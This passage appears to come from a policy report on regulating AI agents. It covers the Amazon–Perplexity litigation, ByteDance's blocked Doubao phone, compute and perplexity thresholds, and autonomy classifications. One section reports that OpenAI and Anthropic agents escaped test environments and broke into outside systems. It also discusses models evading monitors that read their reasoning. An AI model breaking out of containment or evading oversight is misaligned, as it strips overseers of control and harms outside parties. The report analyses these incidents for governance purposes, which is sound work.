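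Perplexity replied that the agent acts on its user's behalf. In a company post quoted by CX Dive, it accused Amazon of rejecting customers' "right to hire labor", meaning their right to have an assistant or employee act for them. Amazon compared Comet to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it.

Neither comparison fits very well. A delivery app runs its own storefront and finds its own customers, whereas a Comet user shops in Amazon's store with her own Amazon account. But a human assistant who buys boxes for an employer doesn't normally send a picture of every page to a third company.

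### The injunction and the reversal

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues, on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which users had voluntarily given another company their Facebook logins. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that Facebook could still withdraw that company's access, and that the company's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. On this reasoning, a customer's permission doesn't replace Amazon's.

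The injunction never took effect. Two Ninth Circuit judges suspended it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, while Perplexity appealed (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On 4 August a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, which defines access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The browser on the customer's machine enters Amazon's system, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the agent's help.

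The panel drew on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others, for the technical details. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that both parties had described their systems in ways that matched the brief.

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. It also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If using an agent against a shop's wishes were hacking, ordinary customers might be committing crimes. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, since the state law also applies only to a person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

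Perplexity won because the requests to Amazon came from the customer's machine. The opinion's best-known line calls the agent "a tool, not a person", but this explains less of the result than it seems to. Amazon was suing Perplexity, and the word "whoever" includes companies, which can use a tool to enter a computer system.

An agent that runs in a browser on its maker's servers might therefore lose a similar case, even if it bought the same boxes for the same customer. Ropes & Gray tells developers that architecture matters, and that the result may also change as agents become more autonomous. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Distinguishing agents by where they run is defensible under an anti-hacking law, which governs who enters a system, but it would be a strange basis for deciding whether shops must allow agents.

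On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Back in the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. The panel's decision depended on what Perplexity's servers do, so proof that the panel was given a false account of them could reopen the question of access. For now, no injunction bars Comet from Amazon.

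Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September without waiting for a court ruling, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials, while Meta had said at launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon had evidently found a way to recognise Muse, but Comet's alleged update suggests that such blocks may not last.

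### Whose purchase is it?

If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its rules. The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as better law than the district court's. But Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented in the same post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. Amazon could in principle bring claims against them, though closing their accounts would be cheaper and more likely.

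Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that copying public profiles wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. A contract claim against an agent's maker is harder if only the customer has accepted the terms. Amazon would then have to show that Perplexity was also bound by them or was responsible for its customers' breach.

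Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers grab event tickets. Customers seem to have operated that software themselves, with continuing help from its maker. If courts examine how much a provider does behind the scenes, he expects the provider to become the legally relevant actor past some point that nobody has yet defined. Perplexity does a lot behind the scenes, since its servers choose every click.

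The ruling on access also leaves open who pays for an agent's mistakes. If the agent orders 40 packs of boxes when the nurse wanted four, Amazon can say that the order came from her account, and Perplexity can say that she was the one using Amazon. But the panel did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims. A court could consistently treat the agent as the nurse's tool when it accesses Amazon and still hold its maker responsible for a careless purchase. Otherwise, people who use agents would be responsible for all of the agents' errors.

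### The Doubao phone

ByteDance launched the Nubia M153, a prototype phone developed with the manufacturer ZTE, on 1 December 2025. A demonstration video showed its assistant comparing prices across shopping apps and booking restaurants. According to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), the assistant could operate the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo and the travel platform Trip.com.

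By 4 December, users were reporting that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. Agricultural Bank of China's app was also among those that blocked the assistant, according to Li, Lv and Zheng's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (2025). Several Alibaba apps followed, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai (Pandaily, *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch*, 2025), and Alipay, Alibaba's payment arm, restricted it too. Gizmochina reports that some people's accounts were frozen even after they returned to logging in by hand, while the delivery app Meituan kept working.

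Tencent denied targeting the phone, and WeChat attributed the logouts to its ordinary risk controls. That is plausible because, as Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) explains, the assistant's simulated taps resemble the behaviour that security systems look for. But WeChat users had reported weeks earlier that Huawei's assistant could no longer start calls, and a company with a dominant app has both security and commercial reasons to keep such assistants out.

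ByteDance gave way almost at once. It disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, then stopped it from operating financial apps, collecting the rewards that apps offer to active users, and playing competitive games. The rewards and games raise a problem of fairness rather than security, since an assistant could collect coupons or win matches all night. China Daily (2025) reported that ByteDance's 5 December statement also defended users' right to use AI.

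ByteDance withdrew these functions so quickly that the dispute was over in practice before a court could rule on it. Sacks visited Beijing soon after the launch and heard from industry contacts that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding how to intervene. The policy on agents followed in May 2026 and the identity standard in June, though an identity code alone does not give an agent the right to enter WeChat.

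The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank whose work Sacks describes, tested six smartphones with AI agents. It found that the agents used accessibility permissions, which exist so that people with disabilities can operate a phone, to read everything on the screen and to tap and swipe. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs, and the phones did not notify users. Some phones switched the permission off after a task, but others left it on after the agent had hailed a taxi. A viral video also alarmed Doubao users by showing a bank balance appearing on other devices where the owner had logged in to Doubao.

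### The laws that filled the gap

Neither country had a rule about agents in other companies' software, so older laws and the platforms' own defences did the work.

| Law | Effect on the agent | Whom it mainly protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer access law (US) | Probably doesn't cover an agent that acts through the customer's own browser | Owners of computer systems | Wrong purchases by an agent with lawful access |
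| Contract (both countries) | The platform can forbid agents in its terms and close accounts | The platform | Customers and people outside the contract |
| Unfair competition law (China) | May forbid both getting round technical barriers and blocking a rival in bad faith | Competing businesses | Losses that don't affect competition |
| Data protection law (China) | Requires a legal basis, usually consent, for reading personal data | People whose data appears on the screen | Payments and orders |

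Both sides could use China's unfair competition law. The revised statute, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to obtain another's lawfully held data by improper means, such as bypassing technical barriers. WeChat could use this rule against an assistant that copied chats from the screen. The statute also forbids businesses to act in bad faith to make their products incompatible with a rival's, so ByteDance could question whether WeChat's security reasons were genuine. American computer access law has no comparable test, and an American company that objected to a block would normally have to turn to antitrust law, which is slow and expensive.

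Unlike Amazon's lawsuit, data protection covers people who appear on the screen without having chosen to use an agent. When the nurse lets an assistant read her messages, it also reads what her friends and landlords wrote. The Chinese data law scholar Wang Yuan, whom Sacks cites, doubts that a single consent at the start can work when an agent's purposes keep changing. He proposes consent that users can adjust as the task develops, but warns that constant pop-ups would become useless.

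Neither the AI rules nor these laws clearly require an agent to ask before it spends money. A platform that refuses agents prevents mistaken payments as a side effect, but it also prevents agents from making payments that customers wanted.

### Who must consent?

While the March injunction stood, some commentators saw it as the start of a general principle. Toh, a technology journalist, called the principle "dual authorization", meaning that an agent would need permission from both the user and the platform. Under the August ruling, the CFAA no longer imposes that requirement on agents like Comet, but Amazon's terms and WeChat's risk controls impose something similar in practice.

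The argument for leaving the choice to users is strongest where a few platforms control a market. An agent that compares prices across shops weakens each shop's hold on its customers, and it can skip the advertising and recommendations that earn the shops money. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse was that agents bypass the personalisation in its pages. That isn't a security problem, and customers who choose an agent may not miss the personalisation. The appeals court said that an injunction against Comet "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, raised a different concern, that broad liability would discourage journalism and research. News publishers supported Amazon.

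The security argument is strongest for banks. According to Sacks, Chinese banks couldn't distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's, so they couldn't tell a payment the customer wanted from one a fraudster had tricked the agent into making. A bank that has to refund fraudulent payments has good reason to want to know what is operating the account. Goldman accepts that website owners need the power to keep out attackers, but expects them to claim more power than that requires.

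Identification is the hardest part of the dispute because platforms can use it both for security and to protect their own commercial interests. If an agent identifies itself, a bank can ask the customer to confirm a large payment, but a shop can also turn the agent away to protect its advertising. Perplexity's refusal to identify Comet therefore makes commercial sense, but it also deprives Amazon of information it could use to stop fraud. A duty to identify would be easier to justify if the largest platforms also had to give a security reason for refusing an agent that complied.

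Platforms can also admit agents on their own terms. Xiong's *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal* contrasts Doubao's method with that of DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, which in December 2025 announced a system for running agents. Alipay has opened food delivery and financial services to agents through its own portal. This kind of access is safer than having agents read the screen, because the platform's owner can offer a payment function that always asks the customer first. It also lets the owner decide which agents may compete with its own. Meituan had not opened its service to agents when Sacks wrote in March 2026.

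## Proposals and laws that trigger duties by a model's compute or capability

A law can also attach its duties to the model inside a product. One language model may run the flat-hunting assistant, a hiring agent and thousands of other products, so a regulator who supervises the model's developer can affect all of them. These rules are meant to prevent large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a loss of human control, rather than smaller harms like a lost deposit. They still matter for agents because an agent gets most of its skill from its model. Lawmakers who regulate models need a way to identify the dangerous ones, preferably before anyone connects them to tools.

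### The European line at 10^25

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

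Compute is a convenient proxy for danger because the developer knows the figure before training ends and a regulator can check it against chips and electricity. In comments on a draft California policy report, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, defended compute thresholds as clear, measurable and verifiable. It added that a threshold may soon stop covering the models lawmakers had in mind if nobody updates it.

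The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, number of users and evaluation results. Point (e) adds the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. According to the European Commission, these two factors can determine whether a model is designated. Annex XIII is the only part of the threshold rules that mentions autonomy and tool use, which distinguish an agent from a chatbot.

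Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. Connecting a mailbox or a payment service uses no training compute, so it does not count toward this threshold.

### California and New York at 10^26

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. The fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.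 The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it, raising the revenue threshold and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, now uses the same 10^26 and $500 million figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

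A high threshold leaves out some models that deserve attention. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting in 2027, the law requires the California Department of Technology to report every year on whether to update the thresholds.

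### Three models, worked through

Suppose a developer trains Model A on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations per second. At their combined rate of 10^19 operations per second, Model A's training run of 4 × 10^25 operations takes about 46 days. Model B is smaller and takes 8 × 10^24 operations to train. A third company then fine-tunes Model A on records of property lettings, using 10^24 operations.

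| Model | Training compute | EU: presumed systemic risk? | California and New York: frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 × 10^25 | Yes, at four times the line | No, at 40% of the line |
| Model B | 8 × 10^24 | No, unless the Commission designates it | No |
| Model A, fine-tuned | 4.1 × 10^25 in total | Yes, but the duties stay with A's developer | No |

The fine-tuning company remains only a modifier in the EU because it used 2.5% of the original model's compute, below the one-third threshold of about 1.3 × 10^25. If it had instead spent 3 × 10^24 on Model B, it would have passed one third of that model's 8 × 10^24 (about 2.7 × 10^24) and become a provider. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 would also arguably put the modified model over the systemic-risk line. A company can therefore take on new duties by improving a weak model with an amount of compute that would add no duties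 if spent on a strong one.

Real models resemble Model A. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took much less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he attributed recent gains largely to better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June, though McCandlish expects that this would cover more of its own models than of its competitors'.

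backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26. Even so, several models that advanced the state of the art were below California's threshold within a year of the law taking effect. The law firm Cravath (2026) had warned that definitions based on FLOP might not last as training became more efficient.

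### The same model, with and without tools

A more efficient training method can make an agent more capable, but an agent can also gain ability without further training when someone gives it tools, better planning software (often called a scaffold) or more time to run.

In 2024, Princeton researchers measured how much a model's success depends on the software around it. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real faults from open-source programs and tested it in three setups. In the simplest, ordinary software picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote a single fix, which worked for 8 faults (2.7%). When the model could type commands into a normal command line, read the results and try again, it fixed 33 (11%). With commands designed to make it easier for language models to search and edit files, it fixed 54 (18%). The success rate rose almost sevenfold with no change in training compute.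 GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but newer comparisons are often harder to interpret because they change both the model and the software around it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, estimated the gap for later models. They tested six forecasting methods on past data, then predicted scores on software, cybersecurity and AI research tasks. For one well-known set of software faults, they forecast that by early 2026 ordinary agents would solve 54% and agents with the best available scaffolds, tools and prompts would solve 87%, a difference of 33 percentage points for models of the same generation.

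Running time has a similar effect. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can test whether it has succeeded, ten attempts give it a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Repetition works for breaking into a computer or fixing a program, but not for paying a deposit, where the first wrong attempt loses the money.

Compute is defensible as a first filter because tools improve every model, so it arguably still ranks models in roughly the right order, and a legislature can lower the threshold to account for the improvement. But a regulator can't determine from compute alone what a particular model can do once a customer has spent six months building software around it. Model B with excellent tools may well be more dangerous than Model A in a chat window.

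### The Code of Practice

The EU answers part of this objection in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

When signatories evaluate a model, they must make a serious effort to bring out its full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation. They have to adjust the running time, scaffold and tools, and fine-tune the model where that helps. The test conditions should at least match what a realistic attacker could manage and how customers are likely to use the model, including the tools they would connect. The maker of Model A therefore can't test it only in a bare chat window if it knows customers will connect a browser. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates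 AI Incident Reporting* points out that providers have to report the results for the model "fully elicited".

The Code also suggests safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These resemble the identity codes in China's 2026 standard, but the model's provider supplies them.

This is a good method, but it starts too late for some models. The duty to test with tools applies only once a model counts as a systemic-risk model, which normally depends on its compute. To designate Model B for its autonomy and tool use, the Commission would need evidence of what Model B can do with tools, but nobody has a duty to produce that evidence for a model below the compute threshold. The panel of scientists could supply it, but they would have to guess which of the many smaller models to test.

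The tests also address the four large risks, so a provider could follow the Code perfectly and never learn that the flat-hunting assistant pays scammers. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Code much stricter on malicious misuse than the AI Act. But they worry that providers' broad discretion and industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents.

### Measuring capability directly

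Rules could set thresholds by what a model can do instead of by compute. AI companies already do something similar in their own safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would create intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. One way to test for that capability is to have novices simulate the key steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

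An experiment like that measures the harm much more closely than FLOP does, but it is slow and expensive, and its result depends on how well the testers draw out the model's capabilities. A legislature could not easily write the result into a statute, because two competent laboratories might disagree about whether novices had improved enough. Late in 2026 the two leading American AI companies argued in public about whether some simpler number would be good enough.

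### OpenAI's proposal: perplexity

A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. If those probabilities were p1, p2, …, pn, the log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all n tokens, and the perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they usually measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text.

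*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed on 22 November that developers adopt log-perplexity as a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures, which its competitors can now study. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has passed a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method, in which monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

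Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, extended the idea to limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

The published figures may explain why OpenAI considered this urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 OpenAI models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken a developer eleven months at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, leaving very little time to develop better monitoring.

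One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it improves when algorithms improve, so a developer can't get under the limit by training more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, quotes a METR employee who considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 903. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.903 and 0.695, and the second model falls inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number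 of characters would remove this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

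First, loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. Anthropic used its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to score OpenAI's older models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
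| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz had already noticed that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company's products improved greatly.

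Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the number by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

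Besides loss, he would track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would verify the numbers. These measurements could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier model for AI research.

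Kaplan's case against using loss as the only measure is convincing, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so their positions are closer than the headlines suggested. They mainly disagree about which measurement should be grounds for stopping a company. Loss is precise but incomplete, and a model's ability to evade monitoring matters more, though the result of measuring that ability depends on the monitor and test the evaluators choose. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), an essay by the data scientist Lorica, also gives monitoring and AI's share of research work at least as much weight as the usual performance measures.

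For agents, perplexity is an even cruder measure than compute. Models now learn much of their skill with tools through reinforcement learning, which compute totals include, but pretraining loss is fixed before that stage begins. Kaplan's last two measures suit agents better, because a model acts as an agent when it evades a monitor or runs experiments.

### Agents that left their test environments

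In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents left test environments and reached outside systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

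Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such events at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they go on the market. On this view, a company has no provider duties for a model it is still testing, however much compute its training used. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an agent's escape from a laboratory would hardly qualify.

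LawAI gives several replies. The main model in the July incident was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, but a model that went on public sale that month also took part. Because the Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", the released model could bring the whole event within the reporting duty. Some authors also think the duties begin when a company starts developing a model it plans to sell in the EU, although the Commission can enforce them only after the launch. The Act also requires providers to attack their own models in tests, so it would be odd if their duties vanished whenever a test went wrong.

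These arguments are good for a model that is on sale or soon will be, but much weaker for one that a company uses only internally. LawAI finds it unclear whether the Act supports extending the duty to such models. The risk matters because companies now keep some of their strongest models for their own research.

The Act's definition of "serious incident" is a second problem, even for covered models, because it was written with finished products in mind. It lists death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment, and lawyers seem to read "property" as physical things. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry.

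California's SB 53 would probably have required even less. McCandlish said that the 10^26 compute threshold by itself had left the July incident outside regulation, though LawAI notes that public data doesn't confirm how much compute the main model took. The incident might not have qualified regardless of compute, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the broader category of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition.

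LawAI proposes that companies report certain observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The duty would apply to the developer instead of the model, so a frontier company would report incidents with any of its models, including small, internal and partly trained ones. This would avoid most of the arguments about FLOP, and a regulator would not need to know a model's training history to learn of an incident. The duty would still not cover a small company that downloads Model B, connects it to powerful tools and lets it run for a week, because that company has never trained a frontier model.

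## Proposals to trigger duties by what a deployed agent can do

A rule must be based on the agent people use, or on the company itself, to cover a small company that only adds tools to someone else's model. Researchers, companies and regulators proposed six such approaches in 2025 and 2026. Several would also address the flat-hunting assistant's deposit.

| Approach | What triggers the duty | Who applies it, and when | Evidence needed |
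|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of actions | An outside action and the data, systems and people it involves | The provider, before release and with each new tool | A complete list, checked against logs |
| Levels or profiles of autonomy | How far the agent works without its user | The developer or a certifier, before release | Tests of when the agent stops to ask |
| Combination rule | Three risky properties present together | The developer, for every session | A map of where untrusted data can travel |
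| Singapore's grading | The likelihood and severity of harm in one use | The organisation deploying the agent, before and during use | A risk assessment |
| Rules on the company | The company's size or spending | A regulator, probably once a year | Accounts |
| Continuous monitoring | What the agent does | The company and a regulator, throughout use | Logs, and the power to step in |

### An inventory of actions

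Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers keep an inventory. The flat-hunting assistant's deposit would have its own entry, listing the payment service, the bank details that pass through it, and the nurse and the landlord. The company could work out from that entry that the GDPR and the EU's payment services rules are relevant.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that software could also use the inventory while the agent is running. They arrange it in four levels, which for the assistant might be, for example: the domain (housing), the business process (securing a flat), the type of decision (paying a deposit) and the single action (transferring €900 to a particular account on a Friday night). Each level inherits the legal labels and risk profile of the level above unless someone sets an exception. If the company has marked deposits as payments that need approval, Friday's transfer needs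 approval too. The software then adds live information, such as the model's confidence or signs of drift, and may require closer oversight of this transfer than of an identical one the day before.

Nannini and colleagues offer an inventory of an agent's actions as a way to comply with existing law, so it would list no duty for an action that no law covers. A legislature could create one, for example by requiring confirmation for any payment above a set sum, whatever kind of product made it.

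A browser tool is harder to inventory, because a complete list would have to include everything that any website allows. The best solution is probably for the company to list the actions it has assessed and use ordinary software to block the rest. That makes the agent less useful, and a short list would make a general-purpose agent much less general.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven legal and policy frameworks, raises a different problem. It argues that rules which overlook an agent's technical design create safe harbours for the design choices that determine whether the agent causes harm. Suppose two assistants have identical inventories of actions, but one has a payment tool that won't run without a code from the nurse's phone, while the other has only a written instruction to ask her first. Their inventories give both companies the same duties, although the second assistant is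 much more likely to pay a swindler. The inventory would also need to record the control on each action. Nannini and colleagues would presumably accept this addition, since they don't count an instruction to the model as a security control.

### Levels and profiles of autonomy

Another approach grades agents by how much they do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

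| Level | User's role | What might happen to the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The nurse pays, and the assistant helps with the form when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant leads and asks for her preferences; she can pause it or send comments |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant pays unless the case is one that needs her approval |
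| 5 | Observer | The assistant pays, and she can watch |

The model and tools can be the same in every row. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. ChatGPT Agent and Comet handled checkout differently, which supports this view.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves. For example, a shop could admit agents certified at level 4 or below. Most benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes a task by itself, so the certifier would need a new kind of test. Feng and colleagues suggest tests in which a user works alongside the agent.

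An agent's autonomy level alone is a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator, which may run all day without supervision and so has high autonomy, but can hardly hurt anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) address this by describing agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. An agent's position on all four is its "agentic profile". The calculator agent would score high on autonomy and low on the rest, while the flat-hunting assistant would score fairly high on efficacy once it could make payments. *Nature* published the framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

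Profiles describe agents better than levels do, but they would be harder for a legislature to use. Four dimensions with five grades each would give 625 possible profiles, and someone would have to decide which ones carry duties.

Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo have proposed a simpler rule, the "Risk Jump", that would automatically classify highly autonomous agents as high-risk under the EU AI Act, whatever their purpose. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren writes that the principle deserves serious consideration but objects to treating autonomy as a yes-or-no question. Nugteren would also look at whether an agent starts actions long after the original instruction and how sensitive its tools are, so an agent that can only query a search engine would be in a different class from one with access to a bank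 account. The Commission probably couldn't adopt the Risk Jump by itself, because its power to add high-risk uses is limited to Annex III's existing areas.

The wording of the levels also needs work before it goes into a statute. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, includes another well-known scale in which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI. In Feng and colleagues' scale, it is level 3 and refers to the user. Summaries of Feng and colleagues' level 4 also differ. In the compendium's summary, the user has to get involved only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading companies' internal agents, has the agent ask for approval in specified risky situations. A payment to a scammer can go through without any obstacle, so under the compendium's version the assistant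 would make it without involving the user.

The word "user" creates another loophole, because for Feng and colleagues it can mean another AI agent. That makes sense for describing systems of many agents, but in a law it would let a company satisfy level 4 by having one agent approve another's payments. The law would therefore have to say "person".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system many governments follow, has done related work, which Nannini and colleagues describe as a typology based on autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) mainly maps the features that existing definitions share. It could help legislators agree on what an agent is, but it doesn't sort agents into classes with different duties.

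### The Rule of Two

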